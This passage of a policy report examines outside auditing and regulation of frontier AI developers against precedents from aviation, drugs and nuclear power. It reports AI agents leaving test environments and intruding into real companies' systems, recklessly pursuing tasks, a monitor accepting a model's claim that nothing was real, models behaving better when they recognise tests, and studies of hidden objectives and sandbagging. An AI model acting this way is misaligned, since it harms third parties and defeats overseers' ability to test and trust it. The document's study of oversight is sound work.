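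In all four cases, someone had specific evidence of the danger beforehand, and the regulator let the product or plant stay in use while it waited for more evidence. The FAA said after the first crash that it lacked the data to ground the MAX. Japan's regulator let TEPCO keep studying the tsunami, the NRC wanted proof of damage at Davis-Besse, and the FDA left open the possibility that naproxen explained the heart attacks. Thalidomide, by contrast, was not yet on sale in the United States, and the burden of proof was on the company. Once a product is on sale or a plant is running, regulators tend to act as though they must prove it is dangerous, even when the law does not require this. Stopping it immediately and visibly harms the owner and its customers, while the harm from waiting is only a possibility.

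This pattern is the most useful finding of the four inquiries, but it is also the one most likely to be exaggerated, because inquiries are held only after failures. When regulators wait for more evidence and turn out to be right, there is no inquiry, and nobody has counted those cases.

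## Evidence so far from outside scrutiny of AI developers

In 2026 outsiders began to investigate accidents at AI companies, but they could not demand documents as the House committee and Japan's parliamentary commission had. The companies invited them in, decided what to show them and could remove parts of their reports. Most of the evidence on outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, comes from voluntary arrangements like these.

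### Who checks the developers

In 2023 several companies promised to let a new British government institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, test their models. Haven (2024) reports in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept that promise, while it was unclear whether OpenAI had allowed any tests before release. In August 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed similar agreements with the institute's American counterpart, now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

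Companies had also promised the Biden administration that they would allow outside security testing. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 of them whether they would keep their pledges under the next president, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

Private evaluators do much of the other testing, usually under confidential contracts. They include METR, a non-profit that studies what models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

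In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August the government agreed on a framework with the largest companies but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller companies (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

Two American states have binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens this to 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to allow outside testing. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers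 deaths, injuries and a higher risk of catastrophe, so a model breaking into another company's database might not count. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that high reporting thresholds in California and the EU keep many harms out of the official record.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the EU law's research exemption covers such tests, so the first dispute may be about whether the Commission has any authority over them.

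| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Must an outsider examine the developer? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government testing | No | No, the company agrees to it | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the Commission chooses to | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
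| White House Accord | No | Yes | None |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord with President Trump, each committing to four layers of checks. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

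Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The National Law Review notes that the accord has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Trump then set up a task force on AI, but nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcement (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*).

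The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

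The larger gap is that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, what to test or whether to publish the results. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reforms there.

Audit firms have been among the first to complain. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit company, wants rules partly because they would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones (*I audit tech companies for a living*, Federal News Network, 2026). Both companies would gain business from rules that favoured established firms, but the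 concern about undercutting is still valid, as Gujarat's cut-price audits showed.

### What outside testers found

The clearest successes involve specific flaws that a company can reproduce and repair. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. At Anthropic, government testers found a general way to bypass the safeguards, and the company redesigned part of the system instead of blocking that one method. These accounts show that outsiders can find flaws that insiders missed, but because they come from the companies, they don't show how many reported flaws remain unfixed.

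A model's general tendencies are harder to fix and recheck. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic trained the model further and released it after its own tests showed much better behaviour. The warning was apparently useful, but Apollo could not have blocked the release the way the FDA can block a drug.

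Outsiders have also checked a company's account of its own progress. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

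Access to unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration only a little. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two are hard to tell apart. METR added more about the causes. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that number very uncertain. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster.

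Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is legitimate, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

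It is also unclear what follows from such a finding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against that policy. If Cotra disagrees with the report, Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

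### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic told those affected on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

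In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic came across another set of tests with internet access and found a fourth intrusion, from January, which the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

| Case | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | OpenAI, and apparently Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
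| First three Anthropic cases | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | METR, by agreement |
| Fourth Anthropic case | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | Anthropic | METR, by agreement |
| Claude Mythos 5 in British government testing | UK AI Security Institute | The institute | – |
| Six further OpenAI cases | OpenAI | OpenAI | – |

The British case arose in the institute's own testing, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced its six further cases and a voluntary scheme for reporting such incidents (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

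No outside auditor found any of Anthropic's four cases, and an outside partner helped cause them. The partner had built the tests in which all four happened, and neither it nor Anthropic had noticed that the test environment was connected to the internet. Scrutiny still contributed indirectly, because one company's disclosure led another to search, and METR's request for records led to the discovery of the fourth case.

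Anthropic's first account of the incidents, in July, was too generous to its models. The company described the incidents mainly as operational failures and wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, after closer analysis, it withdrew that claim and concluded that its models had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic made this correction before METR published anything on the incidents. It might have done so without METR's review, or it may have worked harder because it knew METR would see the same records.

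Testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because it was rare. The first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing an intrusion, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, though, so the choice of exercise matters more than this average suggests.

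The fixes are incomplete. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and later added monitoring, new tests before release and security requirements for its partners. In a simulated repeat of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, so the test may not be a reliable guide to what they would do in a real one. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

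OpenAI also let outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. The investigators were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The two reports are only a limited check on each other. According to Redwood Research, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI also gave feedback on their draft, which led to corrections and changes of emphasis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where noted.

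A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have, and wanted this required by law if necessary. METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

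### How deep the scrutiny goes

In the fullest survey of practice, which describes December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, like any customer. Very few saw the model's internal workings, its training data or basic documents about how the company had built it. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and sometimes lasted only days. Companies changed their models afterwards without inviting the testers back, so a favourable result could be out of date within weeks. The evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Several of the surveyors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they know these conditions first-hand but also have an interest in how they are fixed.

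They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell a reader how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | How far the auditor relies on the company's word | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Heavily | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Partly, after repeating a sample of the company's tests | During 2026 |
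| 3, high | Years | All models, training data and any decision | Little | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Not at all, as it aims to detect active deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and, as a near-term goal, the second for the leading companies. The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would come soon.

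Access has improved since then, at least at Anthropic. METR's 11 weeks of internal data and interviews resemble the second level, although METR was studying the pace of progress, not the company's overall safety. For the incidents, Anthropic agreed to eight weeks of wide access, which the two sides can extend, and allowed employees to share confidential information. In September, it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. This could replace one-off tests with continuous checking.

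Tests before release are still rushed. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. Another evaluator told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. More time would not solve every problem, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

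Independence remains weak too. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models, shares a building with some of their staff, and has disclosed that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. The husband of one lead investigator of the Hugging Face case joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation after the investigation ended. Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. Ties like these are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they don't show that anyone softened a finding. METR's claim that Anthropic had understated its acceleration was unlikely to help a company preparing to sell shares.

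### Audits with a known answer

In a real audit, nobody knows what the auditor missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault and asking auditors to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. When companies train a model, they often use a second program, called a reward model, to score its answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing invented quirks in such a program, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit these quirks and to avoid admitting that it did so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whatever the user wanted.

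Four teams who did not know the model's objective had three days to investigate. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. This fits the view that auditors need deep access, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the one without it. The training data also contained documents describing the quirks, and an objective that arose by accident might not leave such evidence.

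Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to an automated AI auditor. The auditor found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled findings from many parallel attempts.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably tell which ones, even when it examined the models' internal workings. Further training on one correct solution brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so auditors using this method could wrongly accuse an honest model.

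*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its automated auditor did best with tools that needed only conversation with the model. Some tools for examining a model's internals worked well on their own but did not help the auditor reach the right answer. Behaviour taught through documents was easier to uncover than behaviour taught through examples. Marks and colleagues had taught their model's hidden behaviour partly through documents, so their teams may have faced one of the easier problems.

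Access therefore seems to matter most when auditors have the skill and time to use it. An auditor without that skill or time could have full access to a company's models and still learn little more than a customer would.

These experiments also make auditing look more useful than it may be in practice, because the planted fault is either certain to be present or common among the models tested. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 real models had a hidden objective, and that audits caught 75 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest. The auditors would raise about 132 alarms, of which only 38 would be correct. A company could then dismiss any single alarm and would usually be right.

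### Has scrutiny reduced harm?

Outsiders have found flaws and companies have fixed some of them, but no one has compared the harm done by closely examined models with that done by similar models that outsiders left alone. A simple comparison between companies would mislead, because those that invite evaluators probably differ in other ways, like the airlines that volunteer for IATA's audit. They also disclose more. Anthropic, for example, went from no known intrusions to four in about six weeks because it looked for them.

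Counts of harm over time don't show whether outside testing works either. Williams and Scurrell cite an annual index that recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Outside testing grew in those years, but so did the use of AI and reporters' attention to it, so the count could have risen this much whether testing prevented hundreds of incidents or none.

Incident rates per user or per task would be more informative, but companies don't have to publish the numbers needed to calculate them. So the auditors the six companies are due to hire by 31 December will start without a public baseline, and the accord has no provision for them to create one.

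## Arguments for and against carrying the record over to AI

Nobody has yet measured whether outside scrutiny makes AI less harmful, so both sides of the debate lean on what happened in other industries. The case for outside governance of frontier developers comes down to three premises:

1. Developers' interests conflict with the public's, and developers know things about their models that outsiders do not.
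2. In other industries, outside checks reduced harm under certain conditions.
3. AI can meet those conditions.

If all three are true, outside checks on AI would reduce harm. They still might not be worthwhile, because they might also prevent something more valuable, as Germany's reactor closures did. Several objections to AI regulation are about this possibility.

### Conflicting interests and private knowledge

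Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a developer's own checks. A company racing to release a model is tempted to narrow or rush its safety tests, and a close-knit team may stop questioning its own assumptions. They add that buyers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims, so the one that spent less on safety may have a market advantage.

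How much a developer's interests conflict with the public's depends on who is harmed. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have prevented some accidents, which damage a company's own plant, but their pollution fell no faster than other firms'. An AI developer likewise has a good commercial reason to stop its model from deleting a customer's files, but less reason to prevent a cyberattack whose victims are not its customers.

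The claim about private knowledge needs more qualification, because a developer may not know what its own records contain. DuPont had toxicity results that its regulator lacked, and AI developers hold training data and test records that outsiders rarely see. But Anthropic had the evidence for months before it noticed that its models had intruded into real systems. An auditor who only checked whether the company was telling the truth would have missed the intrusions too. Outside scrutiny can still help, but the auditor has to search for problems nobody has noticed, which is harder than repeating a measurement as the back-checkers in Gujarat did.

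### What made checks work elsewhere

Gujarat's reformed pollution audits, the American inspections of company auditors and the nuclear industry's own inspectorate shared three features. The firm could not replace its checker with a more lenient one, the checker saw enough to test the firm's account, and someone with the power to punish could act on the findings. Checks worked badly when one of these was missing. PIP could have replaced its certifier, nuclear inspectors in Iraq saw only declared sites before 1991, and the chemical industry's association never expelled a member.

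This evidence supports only a modest form of the premise about other industries. The best-measured effects are on frequent harms and are often small, such as a fall of 4 to 9 per cent in serious injuries after a workplace inspection. For rare disasters, most of the evidence is historical and lacks a comparison group.

Many proposals for AI also rely on surveys of how other industries organise their audits, which don't show whether the audits work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to company accounts. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the harm to others could be severe, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and a firm's claims are expensive to verify. They state that they did not measure whether the audits were effective, so their finding shows only what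 governments have chosen to do, which may have been a mistake.

Raji and colleagues concluded from their survey that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. A company can ignore an unfavourable audit or use a favourable one to gain credibility. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method, but the method did not address the legal disputes over where the company got its photographs.

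### Can AI meet the conditions?

The most detailed answer concerns approval before sale, the strictest form of oversight. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions drug approval depends on and ask whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter, a political scientist, also co-wrote the strict definition of regulatory capture.

| What approval relies on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
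|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A molecule, which stays the same | A model that its developer or a customer can alter after testing |
| Known firms | Each drug has a sponsor that answers to the regulator | A few leading developers, but many others who modify or deploy models |
| Tests for known harms | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Harms that nobody can yet assign odds to, or has yet imagined |
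| Visible testing | The regulator knows which trials are under way | Developers hold most of the records |
| Little unapproved activity | Doctors, insurers and police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need computing that others can detect, but small or foreign projects are harder to see |

They think enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe are the greatest obstacles, but not permanent ones. Drug regulation also falls short of the ideal. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

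Another difference is that an AI model, unlike a failed drug, can be dangerous even if it is never sold. A thief could copy it, and its developer may use it internally for months. The intrusions of 2026 happened during tests, with no customer involved, so a rule that covered only sales would not have applied. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that hold the models. That would make the regulator's job much larger than the FDA's.

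The conditions for lighter forms of oversight are easier to meet. A government could assign auditors to developers now, and METR's reviews at Anthropic show that a developer can open its records to outside reviewers without the records leaking. But AI most lacks a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and changing who pays the auditor would not provide one.

### Proposals and their models

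Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the oversight under public supervision. Their model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect company auditors. A similar non-profit for AI would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They doubt that governments can match private salaries or keep up with the technology, and they prefer not to concentrate power over AI in one institution.

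They leave open who should pay because they think, reasonably, that the evidence is too limited to choose. An insurer, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could each replace payment by the audited company.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms check company governance, security and anything an auditor can test by querying the model. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this. These staff would be hard to find, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialised workforce in frontier AI safety testing was a few hundred people in early 2026. Britain's nuclear regulator alone employed about 700 people at the time.

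Another worry is that auditors will follow the wrong standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for AI audits are actively harmful because they multiply, conflict and go out of date. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images within about a year of its launch. In 2023, AutoGPT chained calls to a language model to pursue multi-step plans, a use the model's testers had not foreseen. A fixed limit also encourages developers to come as close to it as they can.

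To fix this, they propose a permanent board, like those that set accounting standards, on which companies, regulators and the public would keep revising the rules. They also want auditors to report a dangerous fault even if the developer repairs it before release, because otherwise nobody outside the company learns how often such faults occur. The board would need protection from its own members, though, or its standards could become as weak as those of the American oil industry's trade association.

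The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) goes further and recommends that developers get a regulator's approval before release by showing that a model is safe enough. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with the riskiest class of medical devices. Under its proposal, risky uses such as medical advice might need a second approval from the agency for that field. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's approach suits those uses much better than the underlying model, because it may be impossible to list all of a general model's possible harms in advance. It suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to a whole system.

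Carpenter and Ezell note, however, that financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers could make the same mistake if they test only for dangers they have already thought of.

In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for AI modeled on nuclear oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and most of those that discuss such an agency stress its limits. Inspectors can count uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to see. Some researchers would count advanced chips instead, because few companies can make them and large training runs need many of them. Mauricio Baker, one of these researchers, thinks this could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as past nuclear treaties.

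Chips are an imperfect substitute for uranium as something for inspectors to track. They give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and anyone who steals a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. An agency that counted chips only in declared data centres would also have the same weakness as the pre-1991 inspections in Iraq, which covered only declared sites. Getting countries to agree may be even harder. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead, and China could see an American proposal for AI in the same way.

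### Ratchets, capture and lawsuits

Critics of nuclear power's regulators, such as Devanney, say that rules pile up after each scare. AI rules written in ignorance could outlive their purpose and keep useful systems from people who need them. The economist Alex Tabarrok has long made a related case against the FDA, that it doesn't see the patients who die waiting for a drug it delayed.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that there is "no unidirectionality to regulation". Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to drop its rule that radiation doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable. On AI, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report certain safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

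That disproves the claim that rules only ever get stricter, but the nuclear rule lasted about 50 years, and a bad AI rule could do a lot of damage in five. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the rule, though companies could also wait for it to expire.

Libertarian writers opposed an FDA for AI as soon as others suggested one. Carpenter and Ezell report that one of these writers, Adam Thierer, thinks self-regulation, existing legal duties and lawsuits could deal with the harms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to his view of lawsuits. American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for lost cargo because their boats had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. A court might similarly treat voluntary AI safety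 standards as what a reasonable developer would do, which could give those standards legal force.

But lawsuits over DuPont's chemicals came more than 30 years after the company's first warnings, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the liability of developers that obtain certification, as American law caps it for reactor owners. A cap would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also give them less reason to be careful, so the certification would have to be good. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that medicines, like many other products, are subject to both approval and lawsuits, so a government does not have to choose between them.

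Supporters of regulation concede much of the argument about capture. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the cost of compliance could favour large companies and that a regulator would depend on the industry for expertise. It proposes lighter duties for small developers, compulsory fees to fund the regulator and a body of independent experts. Training a frontier model is already so expensive that rules that apply only to frontier models would exclude few competitors, as long as the rules identify those models correctly. Brundage and colleagues explain that they may not, because early rules defined the frontier by the computing used in a model's initial training, which became a worse guide as developers put more computing into later training and into running the model.

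The historical record suggests that regulatory capture is a serious risk but not inevitable. Fukushima's regulator comes close to meeting the strict definition of capture, while inquiries disagree about Boeing's. Even a regulator that stays independent of companies may depend on a president who can dismiss its leaders.

### Is there anything to audit against?

A financial auditor has accounting rules to check against, and a pollution auditor has a legal limit. The worst harms from AI have no agreed measurement or limit. People who favour oversight raise this objection as often as people who oppose it.

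Even an established test run by a public body can miss important flaws. Raji and colleagues describe the US government's regular tests of facial recognition software, which for years did not compare error rates between groups of people. After outside researchers exposed such differences, the government found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Tests of general-purpose models have the further weakness that once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data. The model may then pass without having the quality the test was meant to measure.

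One reply is to audit the company's claims and conduct instead of grading the model. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, who overruled a warning, and how well it protects its models from theft. This would have been useful at Boeing and at PIP. It only works if the company has made specific claims, and Brundage and colleagues found many developers' safety claims too vague to verify. Some researchers in Hatz's review would therefore require the developer to show that specified risks are below a preset limit, as nuclear regulators do. The missing measurement is still a problem under this approach, because someone must judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough.

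A better reply is that drug regulators began reviewing drugs before modern clinical trials existed. Carpenter and Ezell describe how trial methods and legal requirements developed together over decades, because a company that needs approval has a reason to pay for better tests. AI might follow the same path, but the regulator would often be wrong in the early years. If it approved models based on poor tests, the public might trust those models too much.

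### General-purpose models that change quickly

Two sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that safety is not a property of a model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they give the example of someone asking a model to write a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so no test of the model alone can establish that it is safe. They would put more effort into defences such as email security, and less into controlling who builds or obtains powerful models.

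This argument is persuasive about misuse of ordinary abilities, but less so about models that act for long periods on their own. In the 2026 intrusions, the danger came from what the model itself did when given a task, although better defences at the organisations it entered would still have helped.

Rapid change makes it hard to give an AI model a lasting approval. A drug approved in 1990 is the same molecule today, but a developer may alter a model within weeks of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, and that automated monitoring should cover the periods between full reviews. Aviation does similar monitoring by pooling flight recordings. But airliners change slowly enough for analysts to compare this year's flights with last year's, while AI monitors would have to recognise trouble in systems unlike any they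 had seen.

### Rivals abroad

At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI and Google have told the American government that the country is in a race, and OpenAI named the Chinese Communist Party as the rival. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the argument for deregulating assumes that a lead would last, that safety rules slow companies down, and that the lead would make the country safer than the rules would.

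His argument is strongest on whether a lead lasts. By his figures, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But even a short lead may matter. In late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models remained some months behind, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, a lead of a few months will matter more than it used to.

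Abiri is less convincing when he says that good rules often speed up innovation. Most research on the question concerns environmental rules, and the 1962 drug law probably reduced the number of new American medicines.

The cost of rivals abroad also depends on how much work would move there. Suppose a fraction *d* of AI development happens at home, and a rule removes a fraction *e* of the risk from each unit of it. Work abroad carries *k* times the risk of unregulated work at home. If a fraction *x* of the world's development then moves abroad and the total stays the same, the rule increases the world's risk only when

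*x* > *d* × *e* / (*k* − 1 + *e*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* is 80 per cent and *e* is 30 per cent. If foreign developers are twice as risky as unregulated developers at home, the rule backfires once about 18 per cent of the world's development has moved abroad. If they are no riskier, the rule can't backfire however much moves. The argument therefore depends on foreign developers being much more dangerous than unregulated domestic ones.

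The formula leaves out military power, which most worries the people who make this argument. A government that fears losing a war may accept a higher risk of accidents. But rivals may copy a country's rules rather than take advantage of having none. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards America's stricter drug standards, whereas a race to the bottom would have led America to loosen its own. European patients had their own reasons to want better-tested drugs, though, and a country that expects to win wars with AI has less reason to copy another's stricter rules.

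### When there may be no second try

Older regimes learned largely from disasters. American drug law followed a poisoning, and airlines chose their most effective safety measures by studying past crashes. Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that people can no longer control, might leave no one able to learn from them.

People who want early regulation take this as a reason not to wait. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project. Ord concluded that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to give it a long lead at the end, so it should not put off safety work until then.

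The same fact also weakens the case for any particular rule. In a simple model, a rule is worth its yearly cost *C* if

*p* × *H* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm it would do and *e* is the share of the risk that the rule removes. With an invented chance of 1 per cent and a harm of $1 trillion, a rule that costs $2 billion a year must remove more than a fifth of the risk. Crash investigators can estimate *e* by asking which past accidents a measure would have prevented. With no past accidents, *e* is a guess. A harm with no recovery makes *H* enormous, so almost any value of *e* above zero seems to justify almost any rule, including one that does nothing. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this reasoning. That someone can imagine the end of the world does not, in their view, justify the most restrictive response.

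Near misses can partly replace disasters as a source of evidence. The 2026 intrusions did limited damage, but developers learned from them that their test environments leaked and that their models could be reckless. Such incidents help most if they share causes with the disasters people fear, and nobody has established that they do for AI.

### What an analogy can show

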